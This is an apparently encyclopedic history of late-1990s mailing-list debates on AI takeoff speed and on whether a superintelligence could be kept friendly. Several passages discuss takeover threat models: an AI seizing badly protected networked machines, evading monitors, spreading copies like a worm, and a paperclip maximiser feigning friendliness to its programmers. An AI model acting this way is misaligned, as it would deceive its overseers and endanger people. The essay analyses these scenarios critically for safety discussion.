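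Damien Sullivan objected to Yudkowsky's description of the people responsible for the two-year doubling as "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate new chips, and Sullivan doubted that they could design current chips without the previous ones. This feedback had been running for years and had produced steady doubling, so he saw no reason why the next stage should be explosive. If the tools kept improving but the doubling time stayed the same, the design work was presumably getting harder at about the same rate.

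Yudkowsky conceded the numbers, replying that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback and that it did not describe a plausible situation. The day before, he had called the argument from Moore's law, the steady doubling of computer power, "specious" unless a specialist could say how engineers would reach each level. He still considered the calculation pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Without the numbers, though, the passage shows only that improvement feeds on itself, which can also happen slowly, as with compound interest.

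In the same message he estimated that he could have an AI with greater than human scientific ability within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him. With substantially less computing power it would probably take ten. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed that humanity already had the resources, and wrote that "We passed the point of no return in 1996." The forecast went untested because he never got a project on that scale. A year later Yudkowsky predicted that the first AIs to surpass humans would arrive in 2020, which was too early.

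### Breakthroughs or many small insights

Yudkowsky made his main case in response to Max More, who had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that it would lead at once to anything drastically more intelligent. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that a program's intelligence depends on its power, meaning the raw computing available, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, which raises its efficiency and in turn its intelligence again. The process takes off if each gain produces another at least as large, and stalls at what he called a bottleneck if the gains shrink towards nothing.

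He expected the AI to stall until it understood the overall architecture of its program, then improve rapidly past the human level. He also thought that early inefficiency might make the jump larger. If the first version needed a hundred times the brain's computing power and then learned to work as efficiently as a brain, its old abilities would take up only 1% of its hardware, and it could use the other 99% to think better.

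Yudkowsky raised an objection to his own view. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, he noted, and that might mark a point at which every kind of mind gets stuck. He answered that people do not wire their own brains, so human intelligence has never had the chance to improve itself directly. For much the same reason, he expected the singularity to come from AI and not from enhanced people, whose improvement would take years of lead time and, to work really well, would have to start in infancy. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a message to the list that condensed the essay, he allowed that an AI might stay at the human level for up to ten years.

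Hanson did not believe in the sharp jump. Yudkowsky had described the history of AI as a few big wins among many failures. Hanson (1998) argued in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that, if so, the half-dozen winning ideas would fit on one short page, and whoever understood them would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false and concluded that progress must depend on many small insights that take years to learn. He cited Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO was on Yudkowsky's own list of wins. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big ideas, and he had gone on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

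Yudkowsky promptly wrote the page, with about a sentence for each of five ideas. He pointed out that the central idea of general relativity also fits into two sentences and takes years to understand. He said that Lenat was simply wrong and that Cyc had met none of its major goals. His sentence on neural networks has held up best. It advised catching a pattern "in a lot of small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly", a fair description of how today's leading systems work. But those systems also needed decades of small engineering improvements and vast amounts of text, from which they learned the kind of everyday knowledge that Lenat had tried to type in. The history of AI since 1998 therefore partly supports both men.

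Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson held that history contains sudden changes in growth rates but not in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. He expected growth to speed up again, but said this was far from supporting "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky replied that nothing in history had ever improved its own intelligence, so no precedent applied. On 17 September Hanson listed ten kinds of growth, from the evolution of the biosphere to the experience of particular learning programs, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky answered "None, of course" and added that the valid reasons for his view were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

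Hanson said he could follow whatever reasons Yudkowsky might offer. He asked why he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth, and what "a billion times a human's raw power" meant when machines were already that much faster at arithmetic. He proposed measuring a mind's intelligence by the income it could earn. This gives a number, but an AI could become very capable in a laboratory before it earned anything. Yudkowsky was entitled to reject bad analogies, but once he had rejected them all, his case rested on a design that no one had built, and nobody else could check it. In a later message, *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, Hanson stressed that he had never said the singularity would not happen, only that its proponents had not said clearly what it was or why they expected it.

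### What explosive growth requires

Hanson's demand for an economic argument came from work he had published that June. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. He answered that it must raise the return on the worst investment anyone makes.

The reason is that firms compete to be first. Suppose a new technology makes some projects, such as developing a new kind of car, far more profitable than others. Rival firms then start those projects earlier and spend more on them, until the expected return is no better than on other projects. A technology that improves only some projects may therefore leave overall growth unchanged.

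A technology that improves nearly everything runs into bottlenecks. In Hanson's example, if the cost of generating electricity fell almost to zero, consumers would save little at first, because most of what they pay is for delivering it. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but people who understood both computers and a particular business still took years to train.

His model links the return on investment to saving. For people with ordinary attitudes to risk, it reduces to

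A = (p − n) / (i − s)

where A is the yearly return on capital, including benefits to people other than the investor; p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3%; n is population growth, then 1.4%; i is the share of the return that the investor gets, which Hanson set at half, somewhat arbitrarily; and s is the share of capital that goes into making more capital. With s at 34%, his estimate for 1995, the return is 10%, and the economy grows by 34% of that, or 3.4% a year. If s rose to 49%, the return would have to be 160%, and the economy would grow by 78% a year. So explosive growth is possible in the model, but only if investors can find enough projects that pay so well. From the slow rise in saving since 1750, Hanson guessed that the economy might get there in about a century and a half.

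His growth model of that September undermines this date. Machines that can replace any worker improve almost every kind of production at once, which is the condition he had thought so hard to meet. The date therefore depends on when such machines arrive. The June paper deals less with how quickly a single machine could become more intelligent. Yudkowsky had told him that he didn't "know or care about" economic growth, and that he expected superintelligence.

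### Sandberg's question

The dispute moved to single machines in January 1999, in the thread "Paths to Uploading". Billy Brown had written that a self-improving AI would decide everyone's fate. Sandberg asked why he expected one AI rather than many, since laboratories, companies and governments around the world would be working on AI. Brown replied that he expected hardware as powerful as the brain several years before anyone could write a mind to run on it. The first self-improving AI would therefore have computing power to spare, and would go from slightly above human intelligence to superintelligence in days at most.

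Sandberg called this a "Hollywood meme" and listed Brown's unstated assumptions. Brown assumed that more processing power makes an AI smarter, and that the process takes days rather than milliseconds or centuries. He also assumed that nothing could interfere, although a world with one human-level AI would presumably contain other, tamer ones. The AI would need skills that nobody had taught it and access to somebody's automated laboratory. Its intelligence would also have to be completely general, so that it was as good at deceiving people as at designing AI.

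After a further round of objections, Brown restated his case on 7 January. He did not think a runaway AI inevitable or even the likeliest outcome. It became a serious possibility only under six conditions:

1. People can build an AI that writes software as well as a human does.
2. They build it only after much faster hardware than the human mind is available, which he guessed would be between 2010 and 2020.
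3. They build it before the enhancement of human intelligence is well under way.
4. Minds far more intelligent than ours are possible.
5. Greater intelligence does not need an extraordinary explosion in computing power. Doubling it might take 2, 10 or even 100 times the speed.
6. Slower, less intelligent opponents can win only with greater resources, and the advantage they need grows exponentially with the gap, until they have no chance at all.

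If any one of these fails, Brown wrote, there is no problem. If all hold, the AI at first programs no better than a person but far faster, doing years of work in days or minutes. People lose track of what it is doing. It then learns to use its hardware to think better as well as faster. Its makers could shut it down before that point, but he did not expect them to.

Brown's six conditions leave out how much work it takes to design a smarter mind. The fifth concerns only the computing power needed to run one. Sandberg had raised the issue of design effort a few hours earlier. He asked whether, if making an AI of a certain intelligence takes effort E, making one twice as intelligent would take half of E, E again, 2E or E². If development gets quadratically harder, even an AI that devotes all its resources to the task will progress more and more slowly.

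Sandberg gave no figures, but a simple illustration shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that each step doubles the AI's ability to do research, and that each step needs c times as much effort as the one before. The time per step is then multiplied by c/2. If the first step takes a year, the results are:

| Effort for each new doubling | Time per step | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
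| The same (c = 1) | Halves | Just under 2 years |
| Twice as much (c = 2) | Stays at 1 year | 10 years |
| Four times as much (c = 4) | Doubles | 1,023 years |

With c = 1, any number of doublings fits into two years. Yudkowsky's sum follows the same pattern but starts with a two-year step, so it comes to four years. Quadratic difficulty corresponds to c = 4. Sullivan's account of chip design, in which better tools produced only steady doubling, looks more like c = 2. Any value below 2 gives a finite total time, but not necessarily a hard takeoff. At c = 1.9, the first ten doublings take about eight years.

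Yudkowsky agreed with Brown that software would lag behind hardware. Sandberg replied that if the software was hard enough to delay people for years, an AI would face the same difficulty in designing its successor. He also doubted that human-level AI would be fast. A slow AI might be able to design its successor, he said, but a team of people might still be a better choice for the job.

### Skill, and the first crystal

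Asked where the AI would get its skills, Yudkowsky asked in return how soon a modern person sent 100,000 years into the past would be inventing better tools than hunters who had practised with spears all their lives. "Skill is a poor substitute for smartness," he concluded. Sandberg thought smartness was a poor substitute for skill. He argued that a time traveller who managed to build a steam engine would succeed because he already knew about steam engines, and would find building one much harder than knowing about it. He wondered whether Yudkowsky would find more food than a stupid but trained survivalist if the two were alone on an island. Mike Lorrey objected that survivalists learn to survive, not to make progress. Sandberg agreed, but thought Yudkowsky would have starved before progress mattered.

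Brown expected the AI to learn whatever it needed from the web. Sandberg was astonished that this was supposed to include skills, and said that if it did, humans would soon be well on their way to superintelligence too. He was too doubtful about this, because language models have learned to program and do mathematics largely from text. But they needed long training runs on enormous amounts of data, while Brown's timetable required the AI to pick up skills in hours by looking things up.

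The other question was whether a leading AI would have rivals. Yudkowsky wrote that "in a supersaturated solution, the first crystal wins." Sandberg answered that in a solution full of small crystals, none can grow. Brown imagined the AI multiplying its computing power by taking over badly protected machines on the internet. Sandberg expected people and simpler network-monitoring programs to notice. Yudkowsky thought a guard would have to be smarter than whatever it guarded, but Sandberg pointed out that watchdogs are not smarter than burglars, and that a defender also knows its own system and can disconnect it. In March, in a passage that Brown quoted, Sandberg added that anyone with a new technology usually has competitors who also have it or nearly do.

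Both crystal metaphors depend on the answer to Sandberg's question about effort. If two projects are six months apart and each doubling takes a year, the leader is never more than one doubling ahead. But if each doubling takes less time than the one before, as in Yudkowsky's sum, the leader can have a superintelligence while the other project still has a human-level program.

### The 2008 debate and AI research today

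Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and Yudkowsky's institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local takeoff. Yudkowsky still held that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own AI. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools were so good at improving one another that it expected to outgrow everyone else, and asked whether anyone should invest in it. He accepted that the whole economy might speed up enormously, but did not believe that one small team could do so without everyone else's innovations.

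AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, so part of the feedback that list members argued about already exists. This supports Yudkowsky and Brown's starting premise that a machine can do useful work on its own successors.

But people still do the rest, and Hanson's point about bottlenecks applies to their share. If AI did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the project would go only twice as fast. To make it go ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least nine tenths of the work.

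In Brown's scenario, too, the pace of innovation jumps when a program that can code like a human goes online. That ability has instead arrived in pieces over several years, and at several competing companies at once, much as Sandberg expected. One reason may be that modern AI is not the sort of program Brown had in mind. By October 2000 Leitl thought the "Hansonians" were probably wrong about speed, but he had already rejected Yudkowsky's method. In September 1999 he wrote that human-coded AI would never become relevant, and that people should grow AI by methods borrowed from artificial life. Developers today train their models instead of evolving them, but he was right that they do not write them by hand. A model therefore can't become much more capable just by editing its code overnight. It usually needs another training run, which takes time and many chips.

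None of this settles the value of c. Estimating it would require finding out how much more work each new gain in ability takes, but a company can keep up its pace even as that work increases by adding researchers and computing power. If AI did nearly all the research, it would be easier to see whether each improvement made the next one come sooner.

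## Whether superintelligence could be controlled: the arguments of 1998 to 2000

If a takeoff were as fast as Yudkowsky and Brown expected, the first superintelligence would have no equals, and everyone's future would depend on its goals. Yudkowsky had believed since 1996 that this would not be a problem, because a mind smart enough to question its goals would end up with the right ones. In December 1998 Bostrom told him he disagreed.

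### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence above which this would become impossible. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognize good and bad, but he treated whether it would act on that knowledge as a separate question. He therefore argued that builders should give a superintelligence strong moral drives and link them to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

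Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that an AI might work out what is good, find that it conflicted with the values its makers had imposed, and try to remove the source of the conflict. As the AI grew more intelligent, any mistake in the original values would either cancel out or build up, and nobody could say where a growing mistake would lead. Even a kind-sounding value could be disastrous. A machine told to preserve humans, but given too rigid a definition of "human", might keep them alive for trillions of years and forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He gave imposed values a 1% chance of bringing paradise where the alternative was extermination. He wrote that builders should program an AI to look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set of them.

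Bostrom had added that people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to them, whether or not doing so was moral. Yudkowsky answered that it would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

Yudkowsky's warning about definitions has held up better than his remedy, which was to tell the machine to look for correct moral answers. The programmer still has to specify what counts as a correct answer, and a mistake there can grow like any other. The remedy also doesn't answer Bostrom's objection, because a machine could find the correct answer and not act on it.

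The next day Bostrom (1998) wrote that the builders would have to define a moral system that valued humanity's survival and its gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The superintelligence itself could work out what people meant by their moral terms. He admitted that a mistake might destroy humanity. To make one less likely, he suggested a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the moral system's other laws by democratic decision. Someone would still have to define who counted as a descendant, and Yudkowsky was worried about definitions of this kind.

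Bostrom also had an argument for people who cared only about doing right. He argued that the universe has resources to spare, so letting humans live would use only a small share of them. If human life turned out to have great moral value, destroying it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. He therefore considered sparing humans a wise moral insurance policy. Yudkowsky could not easily dismiss this, because he too thought that nobody yet knew what was right. He could only trust the superintelligence to know what was right and to care about it.

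Brown (1998) proposed a third option. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humans could not impose lasting constraints on a complex system that rewrites itself, but he asked why anyone should build such a system. He would make three changes to Yudkowsky's design:

1. The AI gets a single goal and stops running once it has achieved it.
2. Its parts can communicate with one another, but none of them handles "thinking about thought".
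3. It can write and modify other programs, but can't recode itself while it is running.

Brown thought that people could build this tool much sooner than a conscious machine, and perhaps use it to enhance human intelligence before any AI took over. But he said it could also be used to write better AIs. Somebody would then have to decide what goals those AIs should have, so the proposal mostly postpones the problem.

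### "Posthuman mind control"

The argument resumed in February 1999, when Brown objected to a suggestion in an FAQ on transhumanism that people should program posthumans to follow a moral code. He called this mind control and thought it would fail anyway, because no such prohibition could bind a society of self-modifying superintelligences forever.

Bostrom replied that parents shape their children's values all the time and have a duty to. He argued that altering an existing person against their will is wrong because that person has rights, whereas a builder who chooses a new mind's values only decides which of many possible minds will exist. He added that the mind would not look for a way round its values, because a being with a fundamental value, by definition, doesn't want to change it.

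In reply, Brown distinguished between an agent with a "motivation system", which is free to examine its values and change them, and one with a "mind control system", which includes special software to prevent this. Bostrom claimed that an agent of the first kind could change its fundamental values but would never choose to.

Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample. He said he was trying to abolish his survival instinct because it was a product of evolution and so was unlikely to match the right thing to do. He later added that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion, and that his own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom answered that values do change, at puberty for instance, but not by rational choice. He also doubted that people are always driven by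 the values they profess, since few would accept torment and death for them.

When pressed for a definition, Bostrom illustrated fundamental values with RatioBot, a robot that exists on a computer screen. It has a long list that assigns a number to every possible state of its world, and these numbers are its fundamental values. A second component simulates every sequence of actions ten moves ahead, and the robot performs the sequence that leads to the highest-scoring state. A smarter version plans further ahead and sets itself intermediate goals, which it can revise freely.

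Suppose RatioBot could also edit its list. It would judge that action as it judges any other, by looking up the results on its current list. A different list would usually lead it to states that score lower on the current one, so it would leave the list alone. This is a good argument about RatioBot, but it applies to other minds only if they contain something like the list, and Bostrom admitted that he did not know exactly what his own fundamental values were. He also conceded that a human-level AI might find conflicts among its values and have to redefine them, unless its makers had given it a very clear set.

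### Can a mind start with no goals?

Yudkowsky thought builders could leave out the list. He claimed that an AI that started with no goals would reason its way to some, and he explained how on 24 February.

The AI begins with two possibilities. Either at least one goal has some value, or every goal has a value of zero. It does not know the probability p of the first. If the second is true, all its choices are equally good. The expected value of any action is then

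p × (its value if some goal matters) + (1 − p) × 0

The second term is always zero, and p multiplies the value of every action equally, so neither affects which action is best. The AI can therefore act as if some goal matters, without having to believe it. It doesn't know which goal that is, but it may have a general rule that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it. If so, it can start by thinking about the unknown goal.

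The argument does assume a goal. The calculation shows which action would be best if something matters, but a machine will perform that action only if its makers built it to choose whatever has the highest expected value. That disposition is already a goal, roughly "do whatever turns out to be worth doing". Without it, the AI could complete the whole calculation and then do nothing. Bostrom had made this point in December, and Bill Hibbard, a later critic of Yudkowsky's institute, also made it in his *SIAI critique*, where he wrote that values can only be derived from values.

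Still, part of the argument is sound. A machine that aims to do right, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to find out before it does anything drastic. But the argument gives no reason to think humans would be safe while the machine thinks, and a machine trying to think as well as possible might seek a great deal of hardware.

The next day Yudkowsky went further and wrote that superintelligences probably have no goal systems. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals, though it needn't have emotions. His example was a cold but shrewd military commander, who may feel nothing but has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

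The two men were closer than this suggests. On 24 February Bostrom had offered a compromise, in which superintelligences would start with respect for human rights and later, once they knew what they were doing, get full control over their motivations. If an objective morality existed, they should then discover it and change. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that, though he would rather shape an AI's knowledge than its initial goals. Bostrom conceded little if he was right that agents don't choose to change their fundamental values, because the machines would then keep their respect for human rights whatever they discovered.

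### Cows and McDonald's

Even if a machine kept its values, Brown doubted that its makers could predict how it would act on them. He imagined an AI that starts from the principle that harming humans is wrong. It extends this to all sentient life, then to all living things, and concludes that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If its makers have also taught it that force is permissible to prevent murder, it may blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Brown did not think this outcome likely, but he argued that no reliable method exists for deducing a definite set of moral conclusions from a set of principles. He thought an AI that rewrote its own decision-making would be left with something like a written list of principles, and that no two humans agree on how to interpret such a list.

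Bostrom thought the problem was easier for a superintelligence than for a household robot, because people could state its values in ordinary language. They could give it the desire to interpret all its values as its creators had intended, to prevent mistakes like the one with the cows.

This is a good answer to the worry that a machine might honestly misunderstand its instructions. Bostrom was right that a capable machine could handle the language, since language models can now explain what people usually mean by "harm" or "fair", which seemed very hard in 1999. But the desire to follow its makers' intentions is itself a value that they have to instil, probably while the system is too limited to understand it fully. The makers may also have conflicting intentions, or none about a case they never imagined.

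Brown replied that values would drift in any case, and would drift faster in minds that lived hundreds or thousands of times faster than ours. This didn't alarm him, because he thought that if posthumans adopted a morality we disliked, it would be because our own values naturally led there. He asked whether we had a right to expect more. Bostrom said we would have that right if selection had produced selfish AIs that annihilated humanity and took its resources. Yudkowsky agreed about badly programmed machines less intelligent than humans, but was content to let more intelligent ones make their own judgements. He promised to oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, because a mind wise enough to do it without making a horrible mistake should be able to succeed despite his opposition.

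### The case for haste

Despite this uncertainty, Yudkowsky wanted to build such a machine as quickly as possible. In March 1999 he told a member who posted as den Otter that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and perhaps as early as 2003. He gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence, and 2006 as the most optimistic date for his own project. He thought an uploaded human could not become a Power before 2025, and that 2040 was more realistic, because uploading needed far better nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world.

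Den Otter drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, so a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the singularity until he could become the Power himself, and would wait on Mars until the danger passed. Yudkowsky replied that if everyone reasoned like this, they would all sabotage one another. He added that if only one human could ever become a Power, den Otter's chance of being that human was at most one in a hundred. Later that day Yudkowsky wrote that how the Powers would treat humans was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He thought the chance of good treatment was ten times that of all other happy outcomes combined.

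Yudkowsky was right about den Otter's plan, which works only if everybody else fails. His case for haste is weaker, because he compared building an AI now with never getting the chance, and left out the option of waiting and using the time to improve the odds. Suppose that building now gives a 50% chance of a good outcome, while waiting ten years adds a 20% risk that a war ends everything first. Waiting is then better if the extra work raises the chance of a good outcome above 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. Yudkowsky saw little to gain from such work, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the same truth wherever it started. But in another message that day he mentioned the possibility that mature Powers would be sensitive to their initial conditions. If they are, the work done before the first one exists matters more than almost anything else. The war he feared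 had not come by 2015, so his critics had more time than he allowed them.

### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

By September 2000 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A member who posted as Zero Powers asked him why an AI would want to be friendly to us. Zero Powers thought that if he were an AI, he would resent lesser minds that tried to exploit him for their "puny, little problems". Yudkowsky answered that this was how a human would feel. He argued that evolution gave people instincts for detecting cheats and avoiding exploitation, and that nobody can use those instincts to predict a superintelligence. Mike Lorrey objected that an AI built by humans would be a product of evolution too. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had shaped the AI's makers, but that this did not show the AI would behave as they do.

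The warning rules out spite and gratitude, but not indifference. Yudkowsky explained to another member that the danger under discussion was a superintelligence that saw no particular difference between humans and other matter, and used us for spare parts. He had not accounted for this danger when he told Zero Powers that, if all fundamental goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what we ask "for lack of anything better to do". A machine with nothing better to do has no more reason to obey than to refuse, so he had assumed the motive his argument needed, as he had in his argument about the AI with no goals.

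Leitl thought the designer's intentions would hardly matter. He wrote that the gap between us and the most advanced machines would probably be larger than the one between viruses and us, and that people who study the tobacco mosaic virus don't think much about ethics. He also thought we couldn't rely on the machines' gratitude to their creators, since nobody is sentimental about the cyanobacteria from which we descend. His other argument was from natural selection, which he reduced to imperfect replication with limited resources. He expected the first AI on the network to spread altered copies of itself like a computer worm. It could copy itself much faster than anyone could add hardware, so the copies would immediately run short of room. Those best at getting hardware would survive, whether or not they were friendly.

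J. R. Molloy, another member, suggested breeding only from the friendliest AIs. Leitl replied that the only AI that mattered was the one that began repeatedly enhancing itself and wiped out its competitors, and asked why that one should remain friendly. Samantha Atkins challenged a weaker premise. She supposed that machines could replicate as perfectly as they wished, though she accepted the point about scarce hardware. She was right about copying, because a program can compare a copy with the original bit by bit and discard it if they differ, and a mind that cares about its goals has good reason to do so.

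Yudkowsky asked what goal would lead a superintelligence to split into competing varieties, and could think of none except an explicit drive to reproduce at its own expense. Leitl answered that no goal was needed, because competing varieties emerge wherever copying is imperfect and resources are limited. He thought Yudkowsky's alternative, a single mind that expanded without ever producing a rival, depended on "lots of complex assumptions".

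Leitl's argument needs a population of AIs, as he acknowledged in another message that day. This requirement is hard to reconcile with his own view of takeoff. When Yudkowsky complained that he had once defended rapid self-enhancement alone against "the legions of Hansonians", Leitl wrote that the Hansonians were very probably wrong. But if one AI eliminates all the others, variety can return only through errors in its own copies, which it can check. In the slower, more crowded takeoff that Hanson and Sandberg expected, selection does not depend on copying errors, because different companies build different systems, and customers and investors decide which of them get more hardware. In 2004 a participant in SL4, a later mailing list on the same subjects, similarly argued that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes.

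Asked how he would keep AIs friendly, Leitl said he knew of no method. He could only suggest that nobody build AIs by evolutionary methods until uploading was mature, and stressed that this *might* work. In September 1999 he had written that initial conditions would not matter for the final result, but by October 2000 he thought they probably affected the early growth. If they didn't, he wrote, people could do nothing but watch.

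### Later changes of mind

Of the participants, Yudkowsky changed his views the most. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated benevolence as something that designers have to produce, and analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from ours. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised the goal of a friendly AI, which should now act on what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. In autobiographical posts from 2008, he wrote that he had been mistaken in his youth to trust that a superintelligence would do what is right.

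That year, he wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*, part of his debate with Hanson, that a takeoff would by default produce an unfriendly AI, built by researchers with shallow insights. It would improve itself haphazardly at first, and its values might drift. Once it was smart enough to guarantee its own improvements, it would permanently fix whatever values it then had. Brown had predicted the drift in 1999, and Bostrom had predicted the stability.

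Bostrom had less to retract. In a 2003 paper he argued that a superintelligence could have an entirely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that one that started out friendly could be relied on not to deliberately give up its friendliness. By 2012 he had developed his side of the old exchange into two theses, which Goertzel restated in an essay for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom now counted keeping one's final goals among these aims, though he allowed exceptions, such as an agent changing its goals to win the trust of others.

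The second thesis explains how an indifferent AI could kill people. An exchange published by Econlib (2016) uses the example of a machine that makes paperclips. The machine doesn't hate people, but it can make paperclips from their atoms. It also has a reason to persuade its programmers that it is friendly until it no longer needs to. The sceptic in that exchange agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", a point Yudkowsky had denied in 1998.

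The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended a version of Yudkowsky's old view. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argued that a superintelligence that has to learn complex goals must also reason about them, and that this reasoning might be ethical. Drexler has questioned whether AI systems need to want anything, in an essay that Henson (2025) forwarded to the list's successor in November 2025. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, Drexler warned that our intuitions about intelligence come from minds that evolved.

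In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated Sandberg, More and others online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he now considers friendly AI a failed project because developers cannot inspect the inner workings of their models. He expects a superintelligence built by today's methods to kill everyone. Although he had earlier urged everyone to hurry, he now wants a treaty to stop the work, under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.
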